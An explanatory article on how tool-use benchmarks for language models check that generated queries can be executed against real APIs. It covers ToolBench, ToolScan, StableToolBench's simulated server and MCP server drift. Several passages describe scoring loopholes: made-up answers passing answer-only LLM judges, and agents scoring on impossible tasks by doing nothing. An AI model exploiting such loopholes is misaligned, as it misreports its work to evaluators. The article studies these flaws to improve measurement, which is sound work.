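# How benchmarks for LLM function calling check that generated queries can be executed against real APIs

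## What a generated tool-use query is and how it can be impossible to answer

Function calling, or tool use, lets a large language model (LLM) fetch information and take actions through other software. The model responds to a request by naming a function and supplying its arguments, and an ordinary program then runs the function. The function usually belongs to an API (application programming interface), a service that other programs can query, such as a weather feed or a shop's order system. Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of user requests with a rule for scoring the results.

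A function-calling benchmark only makes sense if the available functions can fulfil its requests, and often they cannot. Language models now write many of these requests, and their output needs checking. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe numerous errors in two popular datasets. They annotated 674 requests from a ToolBench test set and judged 32.7% of them unsolvable.

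### One request from start to finish

Suppose a town library gives a model access to two functions. Along with each request, the model receives a description of both, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
find_book
  Looks up a book and lists the copies held at each branch.
  title    text (required)
  branch   text (optional)

get_opening_hours
  Returns the opening and closing times of a branch on one day.
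  branch   text (required)
  day      Monday, Tuesday, ... or Sunday (required)
```

The API list is the set of functions available for one query, each with a name, a description and parameters. The schema is the machine-readable part that specifies the parameters' names, types and permitted values, and which of them a call must include.

A visitor asks how late the Northgate library is open on Thursday, and the model writes the call `get_opening_hours(branch="Northgate", day="Thursday")`. This call is only text until the library's program reads it and runs the function, which returns `{"opens": "09:00", "closes": "20:00"}`. The program passes that response to the model, which answers that Northgate is open until 8 pm. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides this cycle into five steps: the application sends the model the request and the tools, receives a call, executes it, sends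 back the output, and receives either a final response or more calls. A harder request may take several rounds.

The schema constrains little beyond the form of a call. A program can reject `day="Thursdayish"` without running anything, because the schema permits only seven values for the day. But the schema accepts any text as a branch, so `branch="Riverside"` passes the check even if the town has no Riverside branch.

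Each new service once needed its own custom connection to a model. In November 2024, Anthropic's announcement *Model Context Protocol* introduced a common interface of the same name (MCP). A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. By July 2026, MCP's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the MCP specification, every tool has a name and an input schema, much like the tools in the library's list. An output schema is optional, so anyone who writes queries from such a list may have to guess what the tools return.

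### Why models write the queries, and what goes into a benchmark item

Researchers generate queries instead of writing them by hand mostly because of scale. Iskander and colleagues note that data for this task are scarce and expensive to create by hand, and the catalogues of functions are large. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) presents ToolBench, a dataset for training and testing that draws on 16,464 APIs from the online marketplace RapidAPI. *HumanMCP* (2026) covers about 2,800 tools on 308 MCP servers. Few research groups could pay people to study that many services and write plausible requests for each.

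A generated query is a user request that a language model has written or rewritten (several papers use the word "instruction"). Qin and colleagues, for example, sampled a few APIs and gave ChatGPT their documentation, along with three example queries written by human experts. They then asked for ten new queries and the APIs each would involve. They asked for variety and concrete detail, required every query to combine several API functions, and told ChatGPT to "generate random information for required parameters", such as addresses and coordinates. Nobody had yet made the API calls that the new queries would need, and ChatGPT had only descriptions of the services, without access to their data.

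*HumanMCP* criticises synthetic prompts as uniform and idealised, and generates queries in the voices of five personas, ranging from precise to vague. Real people do write vague requests, but a vague request may leave out a detail that the function needs, so making queries more realistic can also make them impossible to answer. This is less of a problem for *HumanMCP*, because its task is mainly to find the right tool rather than to fill in its arguments.

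*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark task as a user query, a starting state of the environment, a set of available tools and an expected outcome. The expected outcome is the reference answer, which many papers call ground truth. It can be a function call, a final state of the environment or a piece of text that the final answer has to contain. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, compares the structure of a model's call with the expected call, without running every tool. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of the task with the expected database.

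ToolBench's test items have no fixed reference path. Qin and colleagues considered one impractical because the APIs change over time and a request may have endless correct solutions. Instead, they used ChatGPT as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer meets stated criteria.

### Four faults

A query is feasible if the APIs in its list can fulfil it. The library's two functions are enough to show the main ways an item can go wrong.

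The simplest reason a query can be impossible to answer is that no listed API performs the requested action, even if some cover the same topic. "Reserve a copy of *Middlemarch* for me at Northgate" seems like a natural request for a library. `find_book` can locate the copy, but neither function can place a reservation, whatever arguments it is given. Iskander and colleagues give a similar example, in which a generated query asks for a new temporary email address, but the listed APIs can only return email domains and fetch a message by its ID.

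Often the available APIs can handle only part of a query, and papers differ on whether to call such a query "solvable", the usual term in the literature. Iskander and colleagues require the APIs to cover everything the query asks for, while Qin and colleagues count a query as solvable if at least one of the tools is potentially helpful. If the APIs can handle only one part of a query that asks for Northgate's Thursday hours and a reservation, the query is solvable under the second definition but not the first. Readers therefore need to know which definition each paper uses before comparing their shares of "unsolvable" queries.

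Other queries ask for something the functions can do but omit a necessary detail. "How late is my library open on Thursday?" calls for `get_opening_hours`, but doesn't identify the branch. A librarian would ask which one, but many benchmarks have no simulated user to reply, so the model must guess or stop. Specificity is whether the query contains the details needed to fill in the arguments. Iskander and colleagues score it separately from solvability, and their annotators could mark a query solvable even though a value was missing. The 32.7% therefore includes only requests that the functions could not handle, not those that merely lacked a value. Specificity also depends on the API list. If a third function looked up the user's home branch, the same query would be answerable.

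A query can also seem feasible and include all the necessary details, yet still be impossible to answer. "How late is the Riverside library open on Thursday?" produces a valid call, but if the town has no Riverside branch, the call returns an error or nothing. ToolBench's instruction to make up random values can lead to this problem, since an invented company or address may have no matching record. The MCP specification has servers flag API failures and invalid inputs in the tool's result, but an empty list can look like any other successful response.

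An empty list is sometimes the right answer. If someone asks whether Northgate has a copy of *Middlemarch*, an empty list means it has none, but the same result is useless to someone who asks for the shelf number of a novel that ChatGPT invented. A program that discards every query with an empty result will throw away some valid ones.

Finally, the query may be answerable but the reference answer wrong. For example, someone asks for Northgate's Thursday hours and the API returns 20:00, but the reference answer is 17:00 because the benchmark's author copied the line for Friday. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a real case in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the *other* upcoming flights cost in total. Those cost $402 and $306, so the agent reported $708. The reference answer was $1,628, which included the reservations the customer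 was cancelling. All five expected actions matched and the database ended up in the right state, but the item counted as a failure because the reply did not contain the text "1628". Unlike an impossible request, a faulty reference answer can be corrected without changing the query.

### What an impossible query does to a score

How impossible queries affect a model's score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a benchmark has 100 queries, 30 of them impossible, and a strong model completes the other 70 and correctly declines the rest. If the rule credits only completed requests, the model scores 70, the most it can get without falsely claiming to have completed a request. If the rule also credits refusals on impossible queries, the model scores 100, but a model that refuses every query scores 30 without making any calls.

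Neither rule changes the models' ranking if they all behave alike on the impossible queries, but they may behave differently. A weaker model might complete 60 requests and make up answers to the 30 impossible ones. If the rule credits completed requests and the judge is given only the final text, those made-up answers may pass, and the weaker model would then score 90 against the stronger one's 70. Vaghasiya and colleagues list answer-only scoring among the defects of current benchmarks that rely on LLM judges.

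Under Qin and colleagues' rules for ToolBench, a model passes an unsolvable query if it gives up or refuses in its final answer, but a fabricated answer should fail. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, describe the calculation as even more lenient, because an unsolvable task "defaults to a pass regardless of the answer status". Their revision of the benchmark scores models only on tasks judged solvable.

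Scoring an agent by the final state of the database can unintentionally reward inaction. τ-bench deliberately includes some impossible requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, for which the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without reading the ticket rules. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem in τ-bench's retail tasks, some of which require neither a database change nor any output.

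Some benchmarks include impossible queries deliberately. BFCL tests whether models abstain when they should, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) focuses on knowing when not to act. It distinguishes between an agent that says it refuses and one that actually withholds the action. In both benchmarks, the builders know that the request should go unfulfilled and write the scoring rule to match. An impossible query is a defect when it is impossible by accident and is scored against a reference answer as if it were possible.

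### Checking queries, and in what order

Checking a query is separate from scoring a model, although the two use some of the same tools. A builder checks whether a query is fair while making the benchmark, and a user of the benchmark later scores a model's calls to see whether the model succeeded. Zhu and colleagues similarly distinguish task validity (a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the ability being tested) from outcome validity (a positive result should indicate success). They put the correctness of the reference answer under task validity, as something to verify before anyone runs a model.

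During scoring, ToolBench has a language model decide whether each query is solvable, so the same query can count as solvable in one run and unsolvable in the next. Part of a model's score then reflects changes in these decisions. Guo and colleagues decided which queries were solvable before scoring and kept the resulting set fixed.

A check can mistakenly keep a faulty query (false acceptance) or discard a sound one (false rejection). A benchmark builder with a hundred thousand candidate queries can tolerate many false rejections, though the queries that remain may then be the easy ones.

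The checks have a natural order, which runs roughly from cheap to expensive:

1. Test the APIs. A query cannot work if the service behind it has closed or returns only error pages, and Qin and colleagues filtered their APIs before ChatGPT wrote any queries.
2. Judge feasibility. A person or an LLM judge reads the query against the API list and asks whether the functions cover the request and whether the necessary details are there. This should catch the *Middlemarch* reservation and the unnamed branch.
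3. Run the calls. This is the execution check, and its purpose is to find out whether the calls return meaningful output, meaning data that bears on the query. Reading alone would not expose the Riverside library. A call does.
4. Have people review what remains. Iskander and colleagues regard manual assessment as the more reliable kind but too laborious to scale, which is a good reason to leave it until the obvious failures are gone. A reviewer who compares the Thursday query with the API's response can spot the closing time copied from Friday.

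Some benchmark builders make the API calls first and then write a query that the results answer, a method called backward construction. This rules out queries like the one about the Riverside library, but a person may still need to check that the query asks for what the calls returned.

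## ToolScan's three checks, which cut 600 generated queries to about 150

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024) started with 600 generated queries for *ToolScan*, a small benchmark from Salesforce. They judged whether the queries were feasible, ran the calls and had people review the queries, which cut the set to about 150.

ToolScan is designed to show how models fail, not just how often. It distinguishes seven kinds of error, including invented function names, wrong argument values and too few calls. Infeasible queries would make these results unreliable. If a query asks for something that no listed API offers, a model may invent a function to satisfy it, and the benchmark would then record a model error even though the fault began in the query.

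### From seed queries to 600 candidates

Kokane and colleagues took seed queries from existing benchmarks, including ToolBench and AgentBoard, which tests agents over several turns. For ToolBench, they cite the revised version by Guo and colleagues, who used language models to judge the 1,100 original test queries and found only 765 solvable. If the ToolBench seeds came from the full set, some were probably infeasible.

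GPT-4 then altered the seeds in three ways. One was to add three or four constraints to each query. The prompt for this described the available functions and their arguments, and included instructions to use the arguments creatively, exploit functions that look similar but differ, and make sure that each query had a "single fixed answer". GPT-4 worked from descriptions without seeing any data, as ChatGPT did when it wrote ToolBench's queries.

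Another prompt asked for rephrasing. GPT-4 changed the structure of the sentences while keeping the intent and the answer the same.

The remaining prompt introduced irrelevant material. In the main text, Kokane and colleagues describe this as adding unnecessary information around the keywords, but the prompt itself goes much further. It gives GPT-4 three options: add a condition that matches none of the listed arguments, ask for one function but supply the parameters of another, or make a request unrelated to any of the functions. Many of the resulting queries would be infeasible by design.

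The LLM wrote each new query along with the API calls needed to answer it. The later checks could then test these calls, although a call can be wrong even when the query is fine.

### One query through the checks

An example query in the prompts, from the spaceflight environment, asks for two articles from 2021 about the Artemis missions, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The articles must come from NASA or SpaceNews, not from European Spaceflight. Because this query was an example for GPT-4, the checks below are applied to it only to illustrate how they work.

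Kokane and colleagues do not name the service behind their spaceflight environment, but the public Spaceflight News API is a close match. The Space Devs, the nonprofit that maintains it, document filters for the news site, words in the title and the publication date, as well as a limit on the number of results. NASA, SpaceNews and European Spaceflight all appear in the Spaceflight News API project's list of sources. With simplified names, the call might look like this:

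```
find_articles(
  search="Artemis",
  news_site="NASA, SpaceNews",
  published_from="2021-01-01",
  published_to="2021-12-31",
  limit=2
)
```

The query should pass the **feasibility evaluation** because the API can handle every condition. If the user also wanted only articles with more than 50 reader comments, the query should fail. The API has no documented filter for comments and its responses don't include a comment count, so no sequence of calls could identify those articles.

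A query can sometimes still be answered when there is no filter for one of its conditions. Each article in the API's responses includes its source and date, so if the API list had no filter for the source, a model could fetch a longer list of articles and pick out the ones from NASA. A reviewer who only looked for a parameter to match each condition would wrongly reject that query.

ToolScan gives queries with an "incorrect function name" or "incorrect arguments" as examples of infeasible queries. These are faults in the calls that the LLM wrote, not in the user's request. They are easy to find, because a program can compare the calls with the API list. But this comparison can reject good queries and accept infeasible ones. If the LLM writes `search_articles` when the function is called `find_articles`, the builder may discard a good query because of a mistake in the call. If the LLM ignores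 the condition about comments and writes a valid call for everything else, the infeasible query passes the check. Feasibility judges who read the query itself also make mistakes, but they have a chance of noticing the condition that the call left out.

**Constraint validation** is the check that runs the calls. Kokane and colleagues looked at whether the constraints led to "significant outputs", a term they do not define. For the Artemis query, that would presumably mean two articles on the subject from 2021.

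Suppose the query asked for articles from one Sunday in 2021 instead of the whole year. Every filter would still exist and the call would still be valid, but perhaps neither source published anything about Artemis that day. You could only find that out by running the call.

Other results are harder to classify without a definition. The call might find one article when the user asked for two, or return two articles that break one of the constraints. Some web services ignore parameters they do not recognise. If the Spaceflight News API did this and the call misspelt the date filter, the user would get the latest Artemis articles instead of those from 2021, because the API lists the newest first. Those articles would pass a check that only required a non-empty response.

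The date range should keep this query's answer much the same, because the archive for 2021 should change little. Another example in the same prompt asks for the most recent article about SpaceX from the site Spaceflight Now, a query that hardly has a "single fixed answer". A page of results from the Spaceflight News API shows that Spaceflight Now published four articles on November 23, 2026. A reference answer that specified the calls would last longer than one that named the latest article, which could go out of date within a day.

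**Manual review.** People then reviewed the difficulty of the queries. ToolScan does not define difficulty or report how many reviewers took part or how often they agreed, so another team repeating this step could not expect to keep the same queries.

Reviewers might disagree about how hard the Artemis query is. One might call it hard because it has five conditions (the topic, the permitted sources, the excluded source, the dates and the number of results), while another might call it easy because a single call answers it. The condition excluding European Spaceflight is also redundant, because the query already limits the sources to NASA and SpaceNews. Neither of the earlier checks would expose this, since the API returns the same articles with or without that condition.

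People also annotated the queries with multiple routes to the goal. When ToolScan counts missing calls and wrong argument values, it compares the model's route with the closest annotated one. For the Artemis query, a model could search both sources at once or one at a time, and could sort the articles by date in either direction. The query doesn't specify which two articles the user wants, so these routes could lead to different but equally acceptable pairs.

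### What became of the other 450

The cut from 600 queries to about 150 does not show that GPT-4 wrote three bad queries for every good one.

Some of the removed queries may have had nothing wrong with them. Rephrasing deliberately produces near-copies, and Kokane and colleagues avoided including duplicates or closely related queries. Their main text lists diversity as the third filter, while the appendix lists the manual review of difficulty instead. A query and two good paraphrases of it would count as three candidates, but the benchmark would keep only one. If the 600 queries included output from the irrelevance prompt, the feasibility check would also have removed queries that did what that prompt requested.

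It is also unclear how many queries passed. In the main text, Kokane and colleagues write that filtering "leaves about 150 queries", but in an appendix they write that they "randomly select 150 base queries" on the basis of feasibility. The second account suggests that more than 150 passed and that some of those were dropped at random. If 300 had passed, for example, the filters would have accepted half of the 600 candidates, not the quarter that the main text implies. The table that shows how the 150 are distributed has a column headed "Sampled Queries", which fits the appendix's account better.

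ToolScan does not report how many queries each check rejected, so readers cannot tell how many faulty queries the execution check caught that the feasibility check had missed. That number would help a team decide whether to run both checks.

The best-performing model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, completed 73% of the remaining queries, so at least that share was feasible if the scoring was right.

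The 150 queries cover ten environments, each with its own set of APIs:

| Environment | Queries | Average turns | Average APIs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movies | 30 | 11 | 11.5 |
| Spaceflight | 25 | 9 | 10.0 |
| Patent | 20 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Social | 16 | 7 | 3.0 |
| Data | 14 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tools | 12 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Media | 11 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Video images | 9 | 5 | 6.0 |
| Sports | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Travel | 5 | 8 | 5.6 |

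Movies, spaceflight and patents account for exactly half of the queries. Travel has only five, so one faulty query would affect a fifth of its results. It is unclear whether the small environments started with fewer candidates or lost more to the checks. The paper's introduction lists entertainment and weather as environments in place of patents and spaceflight.

### Sixty queries with irrelevant constraints

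Kokane and colleagues used the irrelevance prompt in a separate test of whether models invent functions when a query includes a requirement unrelated to the available APIs. According to an appendix, the test used 60 queries from the spaceflight, movie and patent environments, although the main text mentions only two. Most models called non-existent functions more often with the irrelevant requirement than without it.

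The impossible requirements are deliberate here, so the builder needs to confirm that the APIs cannot meet the added requirement.

The example in the prompt shows how easily this can go wrong. It rewords the Artemis query and adds a supposedly irrelevant constraint, an offset of 4, which tells the search to skip the first four results. But The Space Devs document an `offset` filter for the public API, which people use to page through lists of articles. With that API, the altered query is feasible and asks for the fifth and sixth articles instead of the first and second.

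ToolScan may have left the offset out of the API list it gave to models. Even without it, a model could request six articles and discard the first four.

The example also fits poorly with what the test measures. A model that tries to apply an unsupported offset doesn't need a new function. It is more likely to add a made-up argument to an existing function, which ToolScan counts as a different error.

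## Finding APIs that work and keeping them working

ToolScan checks queries only after they are written, while builders of larger benchmarks often test the APIs before anyone writes a query. But an API that passes may later close, change its parameters or start to require payment. This is called API drift, and it can make a query impossible to answer long after it passed every check.

### Screening before anyone writes a query

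RapidAPI, the marketplace that ToolBench's APIs come from, groups related APIs into tools. A database tool, for instance, might have one API for reading records and another for writing them. Qin and colleagues collected 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs. They kept 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs after filtering, a little under a third of each.

They first tested whether each API worked at all. They then called the remaining APIs to get example responses, and dropped those that were consistently slow or that returned error messages or raw HTML. They don't give the time limit or the number of calls per API, so another team could not reproduce the filter exactly.

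An API that passes has given a usable response to at least one call. In the library example, `get_opening_hours` would pass if it returned Northgate's hours for Thursday, but the test would not reveal that the town has no Riverside branch.

Some benchmarks built on MCP servers have been even more selective. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started with 369 candidate servers and kept 33, which offer 188 tools. Three people spent seven days on the screening. A server had to run reliably, work mainly with text, and be stateless, meaning that one query cannot affect the next.

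The library's two functions are stateless, because looking up a book changes nothing. A function that reserved books would be stateful. If one model reserved the only copy of *Middlemarch*, the same query would fail for the next model unless someone reset the system first. Guo, Xu and colleagues excluded stateful servers because having to set up, track and reset their data makes results harder to reproduce. τ-bench can include changes to customers' bookings because it comes with its own database, but benchmark builders rarely control the database behind a public server.

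Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, used a language model to screen tools. They crawled 1,520 servers on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, and could connect to 627 without buying access or obtaining special keys. The model then tried to call every tool on those servers with realistic inputs and judged whether each returned "real, non-error data consistent with its described purpose". Of the 8,233 tools, 2,763 (about a third) passed, and 416 servers had at least one tool that passed.

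Of the 416 usable servers, 131 had tools that could store or change data. A builder who excluded these stateful servers would lose nearly a third of the total, including many of the servers that can book, send or buy something.

A call can fail even when the tool works. For example, a tool that fetches a message by its ID needs the ID of a real message, which a model that has just connected to the server may not know. Some of the 5,470 failures are therefore probably false rejections. Somerstep and colleagues report that the checking process broke down on 17 servers, mostly because the model had too much text to handle, but that count doesn't include wrong verdicts.

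### What selection does to realism

All of these filters favour servers that are easy to run. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, measured what such filters remove by testing a random sample of servers without repairing any. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers on August 22, 2026. Afsar drew 400 from 7,258 active servers that users install from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, and run on their own computers. A program launched each server once, without credentials, and requested its list of tools.

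Only 195 of the 400 servers (48.8%) completed the handshake, the opening exchange between a server and the program that connects to it. Another 150 (37.5%) failed at that stage, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and 2 packages were unavailable. Servers that did not start accounted for far more of the failures than missing credentials, which are the usual explanation when researchers can't test a server. A few more servers might have started on a second attempt.

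The same program connected to 16 of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers (66.7%). Afsar presents the 17.9-percentage-point gap as the size of the selection effect. Hand-picked servers plausibly are easier to connect to, but 24 servers are too few to measure the gap precisely, since two fewer successes would have cut it by about eight points.

A server can also start even when its tools don't work. Afsar's program checked the schemas of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers and found no serious errors. Yet two-thirds of the tools that Somerstep and colleagues called failed to return good data. The two studies covered different servers, but together they suggest that a valid schema is weak evidence that a tool works.

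Calling the tools is more informative but can be risky. MCP has optional labels that mark whether a tool only reads data or could destroy it. In the random sample, 58.8% of tools had no such labels, compared with 41.5% in the hand-picked set. A model that screens tools by calling them all would often have to guess from the description whether a call might delete something.

Afsar then compared the names and descriptions of the real tools with those in the BFCL and UltraTool benchmarks. After removing exact copies, Afsar counted a tool as a near-duplicate if its wording closely resembled another tool's in the same collection. By this measure, near-duplicates made up 2.8% of the real tools, 16.7% of BFCL's and 0.3% of UltraTool's.

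Every near-duplicate among the real tools resembled another tool on the same server, as happens when a developer offers `list_x`, `get_x` and `create_x`. In BFCL, almost all the near-duplicates came from separate tasks. A model tested on BFCL will therefore see similar functions repeated across supposedly independent tasks, a pattern Afsar did not find among independent developers. But UltraTool's descriptions were even more varied than those of the real tools, so the comparison doesn't show that benchmark tools in general are too repetitive. The method also compares only wording, so it would miss two tools that do the same thing but are described differently.

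*MCP-AgentBench*'s servers also have fewer tools, with an average of fewer than six each. In the random sample, the servers that started averaged about 14, and one had 300. However, many of *MCP-AgentBench*'s queries combine servers, so a model has to choose from up to about 128 tools.

Afsar's sample is also limited to a kind of server that makes up less than a third of the registry. About half of all registered servers run only remotely.

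### ToolBench's APIs after release

Screening shows only that an API worked on the day of the test. For *StableToolBench*, Guo and colleagues retested ToolBench's 16,464 APIs with new calls written by GPT-4. Only 7,311 (44.4%) succeeded, while 1,058 (6.4%) failed for lack of authorisation and 8,095 (49.2%) for other reasons.

According to an appendix, 4,247 of the failures were parsing errors that came from the researchers' own processing of the API documentation, which they later fixed. Without those cases, 7,311 of 12,217 APIs worked, or about 60%, so the failures don't show that more than half of the APIs had decayed. Some of the remaining failures may also have been temporary, since the largest group, 2,426 failed connections, includes timeouts and rate limits.

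The way Guo and colleagues sorted the responses adds more uncertainty. Their program looked for keywords such as "not found" and "parameter", and counted a call as successful if it found no sign of an error. If GPT-4 asked a working library API for a book that doesn't exist, the reply "book not found" would count as a failure, while an empty list would count as a success.

Scores had also changed. On one group of test queries, Qin and colleagues had reported a pass rate of 57.0% for their own model, ToolLLaMA, and 54.5% for ChatGPT. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test months later, ToolLLaMA passed 34.0% and ChatGPT 53.2%. API drift may not be the only cause of the changes, because ToolBench's LLM judge was inconsistent. In three runs of ChatGPT with the same settings, the pass rate ranged from 46.5% to 55.0%.

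To isolate the effect of dead APIs, Guo and colleagues disabled 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools at random, making each one reply that it had not returned any useful information. Scores fell considerably, even though they had replaced the inconsistent judge with a steadier scoring method and averaged three evaluations. The queries and models had not changed, so a model tested later on a benchmark that relies on live APIs can score lower simply because some of those APIs have stopped working.

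### A virtual server in place of the APIs

Guo and colleagues' solution was a virtual server that sits between the model and the APIs. It handles each call in up to three steps:

1. The server searches a cache of stored responses for a call to the same API with the same arguments. If it finds one, it returns the stored response.
2. If the cache has no match, the server calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
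3. If the real call fails, GPT-4 simulates the API. It writes a response based on the API's documentation and up to five example calls from the cache.

The server then saves the new response, whether real or simulated, so the next model to make the same call gets the same answer. A cached response may therefore not have come from a real API.

By February 2024, the cache held 164,980 responses. It covered about 97% of calls when Guo and colleagues reran models whose earlier calls had helped to fill it, and 76% to 91% of calls from newer models. A cache with only the calls that came with ToolBench covered about 12% of each model's calls.

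The library example shows why coverage can be so low. A stored response to `find_book(title="Middlemarch")` can't be reused when a model adds `branch="Northgate"`, even though both calls would answer the same question. New models tend to phrase their calls differently, so their calls reach the real API or the simulator more often.

Guo and colleagues repeated the disabling experiment with the virtual server, sending calls to disabled tools straight to the simulator. This time the scores barely changed. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 73.2% with all the working tools available and 74.2% with half of them disabled.

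They also tested how realistic the simulated responses were. Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 working APIs and chose the ones that looked more like real API output. They could not reliably tell the two apart and chose the simulated response more often. In a separate check, one person compared 50 simulated responses with the documentation and judged 90% reasonable, 6% unreasonable and 4% uncertain.

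Neither test measured whether the responses were true, and Guo and colleagues did not think they had to be. In their example, a simulated weather service needs to return a reasonable temperature, but not necessarily the real one.

### Why a simulated response cannot validate a query

Simulated responses are not good enough for checking whether a query works against the real API, because the simulator has only the documentation and a few examples to go on. If a model asks for the Thursday hours of a Riverside branch that doesn't exist, the simulator can make some up, and the query will appear to work. A reasonable simulated temperature may still be enough to test whether a model can use a weather service.

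The simulator's instructions make this likely. They tell GPT-4 that the error field "should remain empty" and that the response must "have practical content". They also tell it to ignore example responses that are empty or unhelpful and write its own.

Invented data is mainly a problem for broken APIs, because the virtual server tries the real API before the simulator. But it could also affect working APIs if the server recognises failed calls by the same keywords as the API scan. A correct reply of "branch not found" would then count as a failure, and the simulator would replace it with invented opening hours.

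The steady scores in the disabling experiment don't refute this objection, because a simulator that always returned something useful would keep scores steady whether or not the real APIs had the data.

Somerstep and colleagues' benchmark shows how checks can miss an invented detail. They screened real servers but ran their tests on simulated tools, because heavy use of Smithery's servers costs money. One generated request asks the model to find an employee named Sarah Chen, check how much leave she has and schedule a Python exam for her. In their illustration of the conversation, the employee search returns an ID for her and the leave tool reports eight remaining days. A real personnel system would presumably have no record of Sarah Chen, because a language model invented her. Their simulator checks for missing arguments, invented arguments and values of the wrong type, but her name would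 pass all three.

A simulator can learn to return errors. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one called MirrorAPI. They made 200 calls to each available API they had collected from RapidAPI, then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the requests and responses. They also added some synthetic pairs generated with GPT-4o. They discarded most of the failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of problems such as a missing parameter or an incorrect value.

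They then compared simulated responses with real ones. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in short sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. These were the scores for APIs that MirrorAPI had not seen in training:

| Simulator | Successful calls | Failed calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B without the training | 7.5 | 9.2 |
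| MirrorAPI | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The general-purpose models' responses to failed calls had little in common with the real errors. An LLM judge also rated how well each response fitted the documentation and the request, from 1 to 10. On the failed calls, GPT-4o's responses averaged 2.1 and MirrorAPI's 8.3. These results support the objection to StableToolBench's original simulator, which was also a general-purpose model working from documentation and examples.

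MirrorAPI only partly solves the problem. It reproduces errors well, probably because error messages are often short and follow a pattern. On successful calls, it scored between 74 and 86 for APIs seen in training but only 35.6 for unfamiliar ones. Training can teach it that a call without a branch name should fail, but not which branches an unfamiliar library has. The scores also don't measure how many of the failed calls MirrorAPI returned an error for. A benchmark builder would need that number to estimate how many faulty queries the simulator would let through.

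The objection therefore holds. A simulator can stand in for an API only after someone has run the query's calls on the real one.

Researchers still use simulated APIs. Kutschka and Geiger (*Notation Matters*, 2026) compared data formats for tool calls on several benchmarks, including 330 StableToolBench queries. They describe these queries as answerable with "the current virtual server", which is a weaker claim than saying they are answerable with the real APIs. This matters less for their study, because they tested every format on the same server.

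Kutschka and Geiger skipped the parts of BFCL that rely on live APIs because the responses change over time. They also dropped the search and browser tasks from an MCP benchmark because the outside services returned quota errors or failed to launch.

### Storing a plan instead of an answer

Time-sensitive queries, like ToolScan's example about the latest SpaceX article, are hard to score against a stored answer. *MCP-AgentBench* still stores an answer for such queries that was correct when the builders recorded it.

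*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) stores a plan instead. One of its 101 queries asks for the titles and links of the five newest open issues in the software project Kubernetes. The plan is to search the project's open issues, sorted newest first and limited to five, and then write the results to a file. GPT-4.1 follows the plan while the model under test works on the query, and an LLM judge compares the two results. Both models retrieve the same day's issues, so the reference answer is never out of date.

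The plans average 5.4 tool calls, and the longest has 15. OpenAI's o3 model drafted them, and experts spent about 120 hours correcting them, or more than an hour per query. People also checked at least three test runs of each task. Those runs also show that real tools can answer the query.

A plan still works when the data changes, but it breaks if a server shuts down or renames a tool. The failed reference run should at least alert whoever runs the test.

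A plan can also stop returning results when the data changes. One of the hard queries asks for Airbnb listings that cost $150 to $160 a night, are within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena and are available around a date 60 days after the request. Three successful runs don't guarantee that any listing will meet those conditions later. The parallel run would still give a fair comparison, since both models would find nothing, but the query would no longer test what it was written to test.

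### When servers change between versions

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,869 remote MCP servers on Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Afsar cites a security audit by Padilla in which 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

Liu and colleagues also studied 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired 22.1%. Many of the updates were small, and the most common in the published packages were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools, which don't necessarily stop existing queries from working.

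Afsar cites Bharti's 89-day study of the MCP registry, in which the most active 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes. A benchmark builder could save effort by rechecking these servers more often than the rest, though a server that never updates can still shut down.

To see how updates affect models, Liu and colleagues created 201 tasks for 123 servers. Many old versions of the servers no longer ran, so instead of testing the models on each server's history, they had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code to imitate real updates, such as adding a tool or an optional parameter. Another model generated tests to check that the altered tools still worked.

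After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score for completing the tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions were among the most damaging changes, while removing tools or parameters had little effect.

One task asked for morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either a place name or a station code, and the model originally got full marks by searching for all trains between the two cities. The update added a note to the tool's description about where to look up station codes. The model then looked up the codes, searched for trains between just one pair of stations and scored 5. The query was still feasible, and the original call should still have worked. A drop in scores after an update therefore doesn't by itself show that a query has become infeasible, so someone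 has to rerun the calls to check.

Liu and colleagues also tested models on 50 real historical server versions that still ran. The models did worse on these than on the current versions (GPT-5.4 scored 6.63 and 7.56, respectively), whereas in the simulation they did worse on the newer versions.

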